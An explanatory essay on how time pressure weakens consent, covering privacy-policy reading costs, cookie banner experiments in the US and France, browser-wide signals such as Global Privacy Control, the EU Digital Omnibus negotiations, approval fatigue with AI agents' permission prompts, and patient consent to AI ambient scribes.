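# Consent and disclosure for AI use when people are short of time

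## What valid consent requires, and how time pressure weakens it

Consent is a person's agreement to something that another party would otherwise have no right to do, such as operating on them, recording their voice or passing on their home address. AI products now depend on consent in ordinary settings. A patient decides whether to let a doctor use an ambient scribe, which is software that records a clinical conversation and drafts the medical note. A website visitor decides whether to let a company use their data. The user of a coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming work with some independence, decides whether to approve a command. In each case the person is trying to do something else, and the request interrupts them.

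Valid consent requires disclosure, comprehension, voluntary choice and authorisation, the four elements listed in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025). When a doctor uses an AI scribe, disclosure means telling the patient that software will record the visit and where the audio goes. Comprehension means that the patient could explain this back in their own words. The choice is voluntary if the patient can refuse without losing the appointment or the doctor's goodwill. Authorisation is the patient's spoken yes or signature. Any one of these can be missing even when the others are present. For example, a patient may misunderstand a full explanation, or understand it and still feel unable to refuse.

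Disclosure alone is not consent, because it asks for no decision. When a label on a chat window identifies the other party as an AI, the reader can only carry on or leave. Permission also differs from consent, because it only lets software proceed. A phone stores "location: allowed" whether its owner thought for a minute or hit the wrong button. A permission prompt, the message in which an AI agent asks its user to approve an action before taking it, likewise collects only an authorisation. A log of approvals can't establish whether the user knew what the action would do and felt free to stop it.

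### Notice-and-choice, and the price of reading

Online privacy in the United States developed around a less demanding arrangement called notice-and-choice, in which an organisation states its practices and the person accepts or declines. *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008) traces its history. Several countries adopted principles for handling personal data in the 1970s, when the public was worried about credit databases on mainframe computers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, took up five of them: notice, choice, access, security and enforcement. In the late 1990s it chose to rely on industry self-regulation because it feared that early laws would stifle the young internet. Companies published privacy policies voluntarily, and the FTC held them to what they published. A report the FTC commissioned in 1998 found that 92%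 of US commercial websites collected data, but only 14% gave comprehensive notice of what they did with it. More sites posted policies each year.

There was a decent economic argument for this, but it depends on customers reading companies' policies, which takes time. A customer cannot see what a company does with data, much as the buyer of a used car cannot see its faults. The argument was that if companies published their policies, customers would favour those with better practices, and competition would do what a regulator otherwise would.

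McDonald and Cranor estimated how long it would take an American internet user to read the privacy policy of every website they visit. The policies of 75 popular websites were typically about 2,500 words long, which takes ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Using audience data, they estimated that a user visited 1,462 different sites a year. Reading each site's policy once would then take 244 hours a year (with low and high estimates of 181 and 304), or 40 minutes a day, when the average user spent about 72 minutes a day online. Skimming would take 154 hours a year, based on volunteers who took a little over six minutes to find a company's street address in the last lines of a policy. Word-for-word reading would have cost the country about $781 billion a year in people's time, compared with about $21 billion for the whole US online advertising market.

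The least certain input is the number of sites a person visits in a year. Nobody had counted this, so McDonald and Cranor multiplied a monthly figure by twelve and reduced it to allow for repeat visits. Their estimate also describes the web of 2005 to 2008. Some corrections would raise the total (comparing rival sites' policies before choosing one would roughly double it), and others would lower it, since merged companies often share a policy. The case against notice-and-choice holds despite these uncertainties, because even a fifth of the estimate is more than a working week of reading every year, for a task that most people do not know they have. Under this arrangement, a click on "accept" gives authorisation, but almost nobody has taken in the disclosure that came before it.

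### Four different causes

Hurried people consent badly for at least four reasons, including the length of disclosures, although people often attribute the whole problem to "consent fatigue". Fixing one of these problems can leave the others in place.

Sometimes a consent request takes longer to read than people have. A driver in a car park, for example, has to accept fifteen screens of terms before an app will sell a ticket. People rush through much shorter texts too. *Impact of Open Data Policies on Consent to Participate* timed 38 people on an online consent form of about 500 words. They spent 26 seconds on it on average, though reading it at an ordinary pace takes around two minutes. In the paper's main sample, people's memory of a passage on open data was hardly better than a guess. Of those whose form contained the passage, 36.7% said they remembered seeing it, compared with 34% of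 those whose form did not.

Giving people more time to consent does help. *An evaluation of the process of informed consent* surveyed medical research participants and the staff who recruit them. Of the staff, 40% named time pressure as a difficult part of the consent process, and 47% thought more time would improve it. Two systematic reviews cited in the paper found that extra time was one of the few things that significantly improved participants' understanding. A parent interviewed about newborn screening for *What is in a Name?* said that if staff hand over the information and expect an answer within five seconds, "that's not informed".

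Repeated requests weaken consent even when each one is short. Someone opening the fifteenth website of the morning clears the cookie banner without noticing which button they pressed. In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), the median visitor who answered a banner did so within four to eight seconds. Psychologists use the term habituation for the way people pay less and less attention to a repeated prompt until they respond automatically. Consent fatigue is a related weariness that makes people agree, dismiss or disengage without considering the request. Both also affect people who use AI agents. Perplexity and Anthropic, two AI companies, each described approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in responses to a US government consultation, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who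 switch on a mode that allows every action because the alternative is answering hundreds of prompts per session. Clearer prompts do little for someone who has stopped looking at them. Asking less often might help, and a workshop of thirty experts, reported in Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, leaned that way but left open when an agent should still ask.

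The person asking for consent can also create pressure. A patient whose doctor is about to start recording may feel that saying no would sound like a complaint. One physician told Lawrence and colleagues that patients say "Anything to help you, Doc", which expresses goodwill toward the doctor but has little to do with data storage. The pressure varies from person to person. *The ethical issues regarding consent to clinical trials*, a review of studies of parents whose newborns were candidates for medical trials, found that some parents felt pressed to take part, others felt no pressure, and some did not know they could refuse. Extra time to read a leaflet would not tell those parents they could refuse unless the leaflet included that information.

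Strangers can also influence consent. In *Social Annotation Valence*, researchers showed people an online consent form with other people's comments attached. When the comments were positive, 57% consented, compared with 48% when they were negative and 43% when they were mixed, but these differences were not statistically significant. An effect appeared only when the researchers accounted for reading time. People who spent little time on the form were more likely to agree if the comments were positive, and people who saw negative comments were less likely to agree the longer they read. Because participants chose their own pace, it is unclear whether haste made them easier to sway or whether easily swayed people read less.

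When a person skips a question, the default option takes effect. Suppose an app's settings page has "share my recordings to improve the service" already switched on. A user in a hurry who taps "continue" shares their recordings without ever answering the question, even if they weren't confused, worn down or pressured. Defaults affect choices even when the question is plain and money is at stake. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* found a substantial default effect in laboratory giving games where a player could choose passively by letting a 40-second timer run out.

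Real requests combine these causes, and fixing one can make another worse. In *Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?*, Seymour, Coté and Such (2022) examined a feature that lets third-party apps on Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, ask for personal data during a conversation. In Amazon's sample dialogue, a user asks a taxi app for a ride. The app says it needs the user's name, location and mobile number, and Alexa asks for permission, which the user can give by saying "I approve". If the user stays silent for eight seconds, Alexa asks again by default.

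The request takes only about twenty seconds to speak because it leaves out information, including who developed the app. Refusing will most likely end the booking after the user has put effort into it, so the choice is less free than it sounds. The app and Alexa's own system speak in the same voice, so a dishonest app could imitate the permission question without the user hearing a difference. A user who agrees by voice also cannot withdraw consent by voice. Seymour and colleagues argue from the design and ran no experiment, so their paper does not show how many users these features mislead. It does show that cutting a request to fit the time available can replace a problem of understanding with a problem of disclosure.

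### What happens when researchers set a deadline

Showing that time pressure itself changes decisions requires giving one group a deadline and another group none. Chowdhury, Adam and Skinner (2019) found only 21 studies for their systematic review, *The impact of time pressure on cybersecurity behaviour*, and called the research scant. Some of the best evidence concerns phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that imitates a trusted sender. Phishing is a reasonable stand-in for consent because the person has to go along with a request or refuse it.

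Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019), in *Email fraud*, asked 224 university students and staff to rate how legitimate 36 emails looked, half of them phishing and half genuine. They randomly assigned people to work at their own pace, which took 10 to 15 minutes, or to finish in five minutes, or about eight seconds an email. They scored the answers with d-prime, which compares how often people flag fraudulent emails with how often they flag genuine ones; zero means that a person cannot tell them apart. The unhurried group averaged 1.19 and the hurried group 1.00, a small but statistically significant difference. The deadline accounted for about 3% of the variation between people. People did poorly even without a deadline, and only 68% of the answers across both groups were right.

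This small effect is probably larger outside a laboratory. Participants knew that some of the emails were fakes and could win money for accuracy, while a patient or a programmer has no such warning. Jones and colleagues note that people may do better on the task than they would in real life, and that a tighter deadline might have a different effect.

Other studies suggest the same, though their designs are weaker. *This one simple technique can help you avoid online scams* (World Economic Forum, 2023) describes an experiment in which people had about ten seconds to judge whether a website was real. They did worse than a group given about twenty seconds, but that group was in a separate, earlier experiment. Zhuo and colleagues (2024) had 26 people manage 45 emails in half an hour and found that those under a high workload spent half as much time reading.

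The experiment closest to a consent decision is a master's thesis, Parker's (2020) *The Effects of Security Framing, Time Pressure, and Brand Familiarity*, in which people chose mobile apps that came with security scores. The scores influenced choices most when they were presented as a measure of safety, but that framing's advantage disappeared under time pressure. People also relied heavily on brands they knew. If the result holds more widely, a consent screen that works well for unhurried volunteers may lose its advantage when people are short of time.

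None of these experiments concerns AI, and no published experiment seems to set a deadline on consent to AI recording or on an agent's permission prompts. In the closest study, *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people solved problems with an AI's recommendations, some with timers on the screen and some without. Those who saw the recommendation before deciding for themselves were faster, but followed wrong advice more often, than those who saw it afterwards. Much of that difference has to do with when people saw the advice, since seeing it first went with more overreliance even without timers.

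For AI agents, the only evidence is what users report about themselves. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said that under time pressure they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced its output. Some described prompting and approving actions while caring only whether the final result worked. They also said they checked less when little was at stake and more when the outcome mattered, so some of this haste is a sensible way to use limited attention. We can't tell from self-reports how often they judged the stakes correctly.

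### Four tests, and an index for the third

We can test whether a way of asking for consent works for people who are short of time by checking whether they understand what they accept, choose as they would with time to think, refuse what they should refuse, and can withdraw.

Understanding is the easiest part of valid consent to measure, because people can be asked afterwards what they agreed to. The questions need to include decoys, which are facts that the request never contained. In the consent-form study, one group's form had no open-data passage. Without that group for comparison, the researchers might have concluded that a third of their readers had paid attention.

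Testing whether people choose as they would with time to think requires comparing hurried and unhurried answers, either from randomly assigned groups or from the same people asked again later. A patient who agrees to an AI scribe in two seconds may agree again after a week of thought. In that case, the hurry did not harm the choice, though it may still have harmed the patient's understanding.

Withdrawal depends on whether people know they can change their minds, whether doing so is as easy as agreeing was, and whether it has any effect. On Alexa, withdrawing is harder than agreeing, because users who consent by voice are sent to a phone app to undo it. Withdrawing may also have little effect when agents are involved. Jenkins and colleagues point out that when a user revokes consent partway through a task shared by several agents, another agent may carry on regardless, and companies that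 have received the data may already have stored it.

Refusal needs more care, because the obvious statistic misleads. Imagine an agent that sends its user 100 requests, 5 of them harmful, and a user who approves 97. An approval rate of 97% may look like carelessness, or like trust in a well-behaved agent. Which it is depends on where the three refusals fell. Youden's index, which statisticians use to judge diagnostic tests, captures this in one number:

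index = (harmful requests refused ÷ all harmful requests) − (harmless requests refused ÷ all harmless requests)

A perfect score on the index is 1, and 0 is no better than chance. If all three requests the user refused were harmful, the user caught 3 of the 5 harmful requests and blocked none of the 95 harmless ones, so the index is 0.6. If all three were harmless, the user caught none of the harmful ones and blocked 3 of the 95 harmless ones, so the index is about −0.03.

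| What the user does with 100 requests | Approval rate | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 95 | 0 |
| Refuses 3 harmful requests | 97% | 3 of 5 | 0 of 95 | 0.60 |
| Refuses 3 harmless requests | 97% | 0 of 5 | 3 of 95 | −0.03 |
| Refuses all 5 harmful requests and 20 harmless ones | 75% | 5 of 5 | 20 of 95 | 0.79 |
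| Refuses everything | 0% | 5 of 5 | 95 of 95 | 0 |

An approval rate alone therefore cannot show whether anyone is paying attention. Someone who refuses everything gets the same index score as someone who approves everything, as they should, since neither needs to read anything. For a person with no leaning towards either answer, the phishing scores that Jones and colleagues measured correspond to an index of roughly 0.45 without a deadline and 0.38 with one.

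The index has its own limitations. It weighs missed harms and needless refusals by their rates, so in the example letting one harmful request through lowers the score as much as blocking 19 harmless ones. That may be far too lenient if the harmful request deletes a company's database. With only five harmful requests, a single lucky refusal also raises the score by 0.2. Calculating the index also requires a record of which requests were harmful, which an approval log doesn't include. Researchers usually get one by planting the harmful requests themselves, much as Jones and colleagues mixed 18 phishing emails with 18 real ones.

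## Cookie banners, defaults and browser-wide settings

Researchers have studied cookie banners more closely than any other consent request that interrupts people. They have randomly varied the buttons, wording, colours and frequency of the banners and recorded what people clicked. The results are the best evidence on how a request's design affects the answers people give in a hurry.

### From page load to stored choice

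A cookie is a small text file that a website stores in a browser. Websites need some cookies to work. Without one, an online shop would lose track of what is in a customer's basket at every click. Advertising companies also place cookies across many unrelated sites, which lets them follow a person from one to the next and build a profile.

Since 2009, EU law has required companies to get consent before they store or read information on a person's device, except for what a service strictly needs. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of the person's wishes, which rules out pre-ticked boxes. The United States has no federal equivalent. California gives residents a right to opt out, so companies there can collect data until someone objects.

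When someone opens a page, code on the page checks for an answer from an earlier visit, usually stored in a cookie. If it finds none, it shows the banner. The visitor can accept, reject (if there is a button for it), open a settings screen that lists purposes such as analytics and advertising, or close the banner. The code then records the answer, which determines whether the site's advertising software runs. On a site that follows EU law, that software waits for an answer, while on most American sites it runs unless someone objects. People who delete their cookies to protect their privacy also delete their refusals and have to refuse again.

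American websites normally treat closing a cookie banner without choosing as acceptance. In Europe, according to Farronato, Fradkin and Lin's *Designing Consent* (2025), regulators in France and Luxembourg treat it as a refusal, while those in Italy and Sweden treat it as no decision. A site can store a refusal and stop asking, but a visitor who has not decided may see the banner again on the next page. The local default determines what the company may do with the visitor's data.

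### The price of one more click

Farronato and colleagues paid American adults to install a Chrome extension that replaced websites' cookie banners with the researchers' own and added one to sites that had none. Participants first visited 20 assigned websites, both well-known and obscure, and then browsed as usual for a week. At each new site, the extension showed one of six banner designs at random. When a participant answered, the extension selected the matching option on the site's real consent form where it could, so the answers had consequences. Of the 1,227 people who started, 563 produced usable data.

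The plain design showed settings, accept and reject buttons without favouring any of them. On the assigned sites, people accepted all cookies 65% of the time, rejected all 24% of the time and closed the banner without choosing 8% of the time. In their own browsing, the figures were 61%, 14% and 22%. These figures may overstate how willing people are to share data, because the participants had agreed to install software that recorded their browsing.

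Moving the reject button to the settings screen cut refusals on the assigned sites by 17.8 percentage points, or about three-quarters. Fewer than half of the lost refusals became acceptances, and the rest became closed banners or partial selections in the settings menu. Hiding the accept button similarly cut acceptance by 46 points on the assigned sites and 43 in ordinary browsing, where most people who no longer accepted closed the banner instead. Reaching the settings took about four extra seconds. Roughly seven in ten people who would have accepted, and a similar share of those who would have refused, did not take that time to get the option they preferred. Confusion may explain part of the effect of hiding "accept", since real websites never do it.

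Visual tricks had much smaller effects. Putting the accept button at the top raised acceptance by 3.8 points in ordinary browsing and had no clear effect on the assigned sites. Also greying out the other buttons had no additional effect. Putting the reject button at the top raised refusals by 2 points.

Participants understood cookies better than they understood the banner. Fewer than 4% said they were unsure what cookies do, and most could name a benefit and a cost of sharing data. But 52% believed that closing the banner with the X rejected cookies, and only 22% believed that it accepted them. If we count each closed banner as what the participant thought it meant, about 30% of answers in both parts of the study were meant as refusals. On the plain banner, people browsing for themselves pressed the reject button only 14% of the time. So many of those who thought they had refused had left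 the default in place, which on most American sites allowed tracking.

### What the French regulator's experiment adds

For *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions*, Bielova, Litvine and colleagues (2024) worked with the French data protection authority, which wanted evidence for setting rules. They asked 3,947 people in France to look up product details on three fictitious shopping websites that participants believed were real. Each person saw one of six banner designs on the first two sites. On the third, everyone saw the plain banner, with identical accept and decline buttons, to test whether the earlier design had formed a habit.

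| Banner on the first two sites | Refused or personalised, first site | Refused or personalised, third site (plain banner for all) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 17% | 19% |
| Decline button only on a second screen | 4% | 10% |
| Accept button highlighted | 18% | No significant change |
| Decline button highlighted | 34% | 30% |
| Traffic-light colours and familiar symbols | 38% | 27% |
| Buttons that state the consequences | 47% | 36% |

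The hidden button cut refusals by roughly three-quarters, about as much as in the American study. Highlighting the decline button doubled refusals, but the American study didn't test this; it only moved "reject" to the top. Both studies found that drawing attention to "accept" changed little. Half of the French participants who accepted said they did so out of habit, and a brighter accept button can't have much effect on people who would have pressed it anyway. An unusual banner may interrupt that habit, which would also explain why people spent 5.7 seconds on the traffic-light and consequences banners and 4.1 seconds on the plain one.

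On the banner with the highest refusal rate, the buttons read "Accept to be tracked" and "Continue without being tracked". It is debatable whether this banner helped people choose or pushed them to refuse. In a survey after the task, 31% of participants said they were not comfortable sharing data in any way, and 52% were comfortable even without knowing how companies would use it. From this, Bielova and colleagues estimate that between 31% and 48% would refuse or personalise if their clicks matched their views. The rates for all three designs that encouraged refusal fell in that range, but matching totals do not show that the right people refused. Checking that would require comparing each person's stated view with their own click, as would calculating Youden's index.

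The researchers also reminded participants of their choice and asked if they were satisfied with it. With the consequences banner, 64% were satisfied, compared with 54% with the plain banner and 44% when the decline button was hidden. This is some evidence that the clearer buttons brought choices closer to what people would want on reflection. However, the word "tracked" is accurate but not neutral, and people who saw the clearer buttons were also less likely to feel that the banner had been designed in their interest.

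Real websites mostly use the design that did worst in both experiments. Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues (2025), in *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners*, wrote software to find and analyse consent banners on 254,148 popular websites in 31 European countries. Two-thirds of the sites had one, but only 15% met minimal legal requirements, mostly because the rest lacked a reject option. They found little evidence that regulators' guidance and fines had improved compliance.

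Consent management platforms, companies that sell ready-made banners, supplied 67% of the banners in the study, and three organisations held 37% of the market. A site's choice of platform accounted for 18% of the variation in compliance. Some of that variation may come from the customers, because a company that wants to hide its reject button can choose a supplier that makes this easy. Even so, a regulator would change far more banners by getting the three largest suppliers to put a reject button on every template than by fining websites individually.

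### Does repetition wear people out?

The one experiment here that varied the number of cookie banners did not find consent fatigue, in which people see so many banners that they stop thinking about them. Complaints about banners usually claim that this happens. In September 2025, the European Commission named consent fatigue as a reason for revising the cookie rules, and *Ban Cookie Banners* (Klonick, 2025) describes widespread "banner fatigue" in Europe.

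In the American study, the extension showed banners to half the participants at most once every ten minutes during their week of ordinary browsing, and to the other half at most once an hour. The first group saw banners on 53% of the sites they visited and the second group on 30%, but the two groups accepted, rejected and closed them at almost the same rates. The data rule out a difference of more than about seven percentage points. *Data Sharing and Website Competition* (2024), an earlier draft of the paper, reported "no evidence that frequent pop-ups increase choice fatigue", and the 2025 version keeps this result.

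The same data contain a hint of fatigue. The share of banners that people closed without choosing rose by about two percentage points a day over the week. Farronato and colleagues attribute this to waning interest in the study. But when they compared each participant's later answers with that participant's own earlier ones, the number of sites visited predicted the answers and the day of the study no longer did. With every ten further sites, the chance of closing the banner rose by 2.3 percentage points and the chance of accepting fell by 2. That looks more like an effect of repetition than of passing time. This evidence is weaker than the randomised comparison because participants chose how many sites to visit.

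Before the experiment began, every participant had also answered about 20 banners on the assigned sites, and most had seen similar pop-ups for years. Bielova and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people form a habitual response to a dialogue box after seeing it once or twice. If habits form that quickly, both groups already had them when the week began, and showing one group fewer banners would not remove them.

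The idea that people learn to accept consent requests predates the modern cookie banner. In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell varied a consent dialogue shown to about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People accepted more often the more the dialogue resembled a software licence agreement, and less often when polite wording stressed that the choice was voluntary. The researchers concluded that years of licence agreements had taught even privacy-minded people to click "accept" on anything similar. This explanation was an inference, because the experiment randomised the dialogue but not people's past exposure to licence agreements.

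The French experiment tested whether earlier banners affect how people respond to later ones. After only two banners without a visible decline button, people refused or personalised a plain banner 10% of the time, compared with 19% among people who had seen only plain banners. The second group did not refuse less often by the third banner, so repetition alone had no visible effect over three banners. Bielova and colleagues caution that they measured the effect of the earlier banners within minutes, when it was probably strongest.

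These studies support habituation better than fatigue. People quickly learn which button dismisses a banner and keep pressing it, whether they see fifteen banners a day or thirty. There is much less evidence that each extra banner makes the next answer worse. If habituation is the better explanation, rules that only reduce the number of banners would save time without making people think harder about those that remain.

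### What one answer for every site would save

In ordinary browsing, participants in the American study spent 7.3 seconds on each plain banner and visited 53 different sites a week. If every site had a banner, they would spend about six and a half minutes a week on banners, worth about $4 at the average American wage.

Farronato and colleagues used their results to estimate how much different rules would be worth to users. They inferred how much people value each option from how often they choose it, and how much they dislike an extra click from how often they avoid one. They then converted these values to dollars using the time a click takes and the participant's income. Where people misunderstand what closing a banner does, the estimates are based on what actually happens to them. The model divides users into acceptors (45%), who like sharing data; rejectors (18%), who strongly dislike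 it; and discerners (37%), who mildly favour accepting but are readier to adjust settings. Only the differences between the rows below are meaningful.

| Rule | Average, $ per week | Acceptors | Rejectors | Discerners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical US banner: reject hidden, closing means accept | 2.03 | 2.69 | −2.63 | 3.43 |
| European norm: plain banner, closing means reject | 2.58 | 2.66 | 0.91 | 3.28 |
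| Plain banner, closing means accept | 2.65 | 2.92 | −0.12 | 3.63 |
| No banners, every site accepts | 5.81 | 6.94 | 0.37 | 7.01 |
| No banners, every site rejects | 4.98 | 4.76 | 5.03 | 5.24 |
| One choice in the browser for all sites | 6.63 | 6.94 | 5.03 | 7.01 |

On average, every rule without banners does better than every rule with them, and letting each person choose once in the browser does best. Discerners gain too, although they can no longer answer differently on different sites. The plain banner would be as good as a single browser choice only if people could answer it in 0.64 seconds. In the researchers' survey, 62% of participants preferred a tool that would answer banners for them, and 13% preferred answering each one themselves. Bielova and colleagues also found that 62% of their French participants would be willing to use such a tool.

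The size of the gain depends on generous assumptions. The model assumes that each of the 53 sites has a banner, which is not true of the American web today. It also assumes that everyone answers the browser's question and that the browser company presents it fairly. A company that earns money from advertising might not, and one badly designed question would then affect a person's answers on every site.

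A default chosen with the model can match most people's preferences and still record agreement from people who did not understand what they were agreeing to. Farronato and colleagues conclude that the best banner is a plain one that treats closing as acceptance, because most people would have accepted. The average gain over the European norm is seven cents a week, while people who would reject cookies lose about a dollar. A person who closes the banner believing that this refuses cookies has not consented, even if most others would have. Telling people plainly what closing does raises the average gain by another 24 cents, and those who would reject cookies gain the most.

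### The case for abolishing banners

Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University in New York, thinks that no redesign will help and that lawmakers should repeal the banner requirement. She argues that people can't give meaningful consent through banners because they lack the time to read policies, as McDonald and Cranor calculated, and because companies control the timing and wording of the request. Clicking still gives companies legal cover. Banners also target an ageing technology, because advertisers increasingly track people by other means, such as fingerprinting, which recognises a device from its particular combination of settings.

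Klonick cites an estimate by the compliance firm Legiscope that Europeans spend 575 million hours a year on banners. That is a little over an hour for each person in the EU, which is plausible given the American timings. Her environmental argument is weaker, because the article behind her carbon figure is about the carbon footprint of cookies themselves, which would still use energy if the banners vanished.

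Klonick's strongest argument is that banners leave governments and companies with little reason to push for rules that would limit tracking directly. Governments can point to banners as proof that they have dealt with online privacy, and companies that have paid for a compliance system prefer to keep it. She concedes that banners made tracking visible to ordinary people and applied the same duty to every company, but she thinks these benefits are too small to justify keeping them.

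The legal scholar Ryan Calo made one of the best replies to Klonick, though he was not answering her, when he argued in 2012 that it was premature to give up on notice as a tool of privacy law. Klonick acknowledges his position. She also borrows from his later essay on pandemic contact-tracing apps, in which he asked why anyone should design rules for a tool that does not work. She responds directly to Robin Kar and Xiaowei Yu, who want courts to enforce privacy terms only as far as both sides understood them. Klonick argues that banners come from legislation, not judges, so better contract doctrine would not remove them.

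The experiments also suggest that banners can work. Refusals in France ranged from 4% to 47% depending on the buttons, and the American participants mostly knew what cookies were for. A banner with two equal buttons gives at least a crude record of what people want. The criticism that banners regulate the wrong technology is only partly right. Nouwens and colleagues point out that the EU rule covers any reading or storing of information on a device, including fingerprinting, so the failure lies more in enforcement than in the law's scope.

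The effect of removing cookie banners depends mostly on what replaces them. If lawmakers repealed the requirement and left tracking legal, the result would resemble the "every site accepts" row in the table. Most people would be better off, mainly because they would save time, but people who reject cookies would do worse than under the European norm. Klonick wants to avoid that outcome and proposes limits on behavioural advertising, duties of loyalty for companies that hold data, protective design and browser-wide signals. But she wants banners removed first, to clear the way for these measures. That order is risky for the people who care most about privacy, because the companies that she says resist new rules would face no rule until legislators agreed on one.

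### How a browser-wide signal works

The signal in use today is Global Privacy Control, or GPC. When a user turns it on, the browser adds a short line, `Sec-GPC: 1`, to every page request. The website's server can read that line before responding, and code on the page can check for the same setting. The user sees no banner and clicks nothing. Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo's browser have the setting built in, and Chrome users can add it with an extension.

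An older signal, Do Not Track, worked in the same way but failed because websites had no obligation to respond, and most ignored it. Klonick says that no browsers adopted it, but the major ones did offer it. By contrast, Farronato and colleagues count twelve US state privacy laws that require companies to respect GPC, and California's attorney general treats it as a valid opt-out. California's Opt Me Out Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, also requires browser makers to include such an opt-out setting from January 1, 2027. Until then, a Californian who uses Chrome has to know that the signal exists and install something to send it.

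The economists call the browser setting in their model GPC, but the real GPC does less. In the model, people can accept everywhere, reject everywhere or apply one customised selection. The real signal can only express an objection, and a browser with the setting switched off sends nothing. This works in California, where companies may collect data until someone objects. In Europe, not objecting doesn't count as consent, so people who are happy to accept would still have to answer a banner on every site. In the model these people are the large majority, since both acceptors and discerners would choose to accept everywhere. Most of the estimated European gain therefore depends on a signal that can also express consent.

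Consenting through a browser-wide signal raises a legal difficulty that refusing does not. The GDPR requires consent to be specific, and a person who agrees in advance to every purpose on every future website has not agreed to anything in particular. The same difficulty affects any standing permission, an approval given once for a class of later actions. More detailed settings would help, but people would have to do some of the reading that the signal was meant to save them. The signal does make consent much easier to withdraw, because one switch changes what the browser sends to every site from then on, though it does not recall data that companies have already collected.

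### The EU proposal and what remains of it

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law with two main articles on cookies. One would move the consent rules into the GDPR, and the other, Article 88b, would require websites to honour machine-readable choices sent by a browser.

The Council, which represents the member states, removed Article 88b from its draft on June 18, 2026. Dachwitz (2026) reported in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* that the removal followed intensive lobbying, and named Germany and Google among those who wanted to keep banners. In September, 19 digital rights groups sent the EU institutions an open letter asking them to restore the idea, Euractiv reported in *Simplification des bannières de cookies*. The groups want signals that bind websites separately for each company and each purpose,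 according to Rijo (2026) in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*. Such signals would partly meet the GDPR's requirement that consent be specific.

Despite the letter, the Council's negotiating position, which member states agreed on October 21, 2026, deletes both articles, Rijo reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait* (2026). The position keeps banners but would reduce their number in two ways. Websites would not need consent for six listed purposes, including counting visitors and measuring advertisements that depend only on the page being read. After a user refuses, a site would also have to wait four months before asking again.

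The waiting period would help people who return to the same sites and refuse each time. It would not help on first visits, and the Americans in the browser experiment visited 53 different sites in a week. The text also would not make the remaining banners easier to understand or stop websites from ignoring a browser's signal.

The Council's text of the same package would also amend the GDPR to state that companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI systems on the ground of "legitimate interest", which requires no consent (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Many AI companies already rely on this ground, but whether they may legally do so is disputed.

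None of this is law yet. Negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament adopts its position, which Cornelißen expects in February 2027. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. The camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). Parliament's version could restore the browser signal, but the member states that removed it would then have to accept it.

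## Asking patients about an AI scribe during the visit

A patient who refuses an ambient scribe has to tell the doctor they came to for help, who will then have to type the notes, whereas people answer a cookie banner alone and no one notices if they refuse. The doctor is also short of time and decides how much of the visit to spend explaining the software.

### From the record button to the finished note

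*Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* (Duggan, Gervase and colleagues, 2025) describes how a scribe fits into a visit at the University of Pennsylvania's clinics. The doctor opens the appointment in a phone app, confirms that the patient and everyone else in the room agree to an audio recording, and presses a button to start it. When the doctor stops the recording, the software drafts a note, usually in less than a minute, with sections such as the patient's history, the examination and the treatment plan. Speech recognition transcribes the conversation, and a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, summarises it. The doctor then reviews and corrects the draft.

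Health organisations differ in what data their AI scribes keep. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, does not keep the audio, according to its *Quality assurance informs large scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation*. Tan, Rafi and colleagues report in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (2026) that Singapore General Hospital built its own scribe, which transcribes speech as it arrives and stores no recording. At New York University (NYU), a physician told Lawrence and colleagues that the product team planned to store data for up to a year and study the transcripts to improve the technology. A patient told only that "this records our conversation" cannot know which arrangement applies.

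What doctors must tell patients about an AI scribe also depends on where they practise. Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, analysed 74 official English-language documents relevant to AI scribes, only 13 of which address them directly. Regulators and health bodies commonly expect clinicians to tell patients about the software, but they differ on whether patients must agree to it. Some accept a poster or leaflet as notice, while guidance in Saskatchewan, Canada, asks for express written consent. Singapore General Hospital doesn't require explicit consent, because its tool only supports documentation and keeps no audio. Texas requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to disclose it, and some lawyers think the law covers any note that AI helped to write, according to Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026).

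Lawrence and colleagues also reviewed health organisations' public documents and found that the most common way to get consent was for the clinician to ask aloud at the visit. The companies that sell scribes mostly left consent to the hospitals.

### A brief request and a fuller one

The NYU study is the main source of numbers on how patients' answers vary with the wording of that spoken request. Lawrence and colleagues observed and interviewed 18 clinicians who used a scribe, and gave an hour-long survey to 103 patients who had already had a visit where one was used. When patients received basic information about the technology, 84 (81.6%) agreed to its use, but only 57 (55.3%) agreed when the wording also covered the AI features, data storage and the companies involved.

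With the fuller wording, 27 fewer people agreed, a drop of about a third from the brief wording. The survey can't establish that framing affects consent rates, although *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and other healthcare, takes the drop as evidence that it does. The same 103 patients answered both versions, so the survey did not compare randomly assigned groups. It also mixed questions about real visits with hypothetical scenarios, in which refusing has no consequences. Patients who see a second, longer version may guess that the researchers consider the added details worrying. Lawrence and colleagues say they cannot identify causes.

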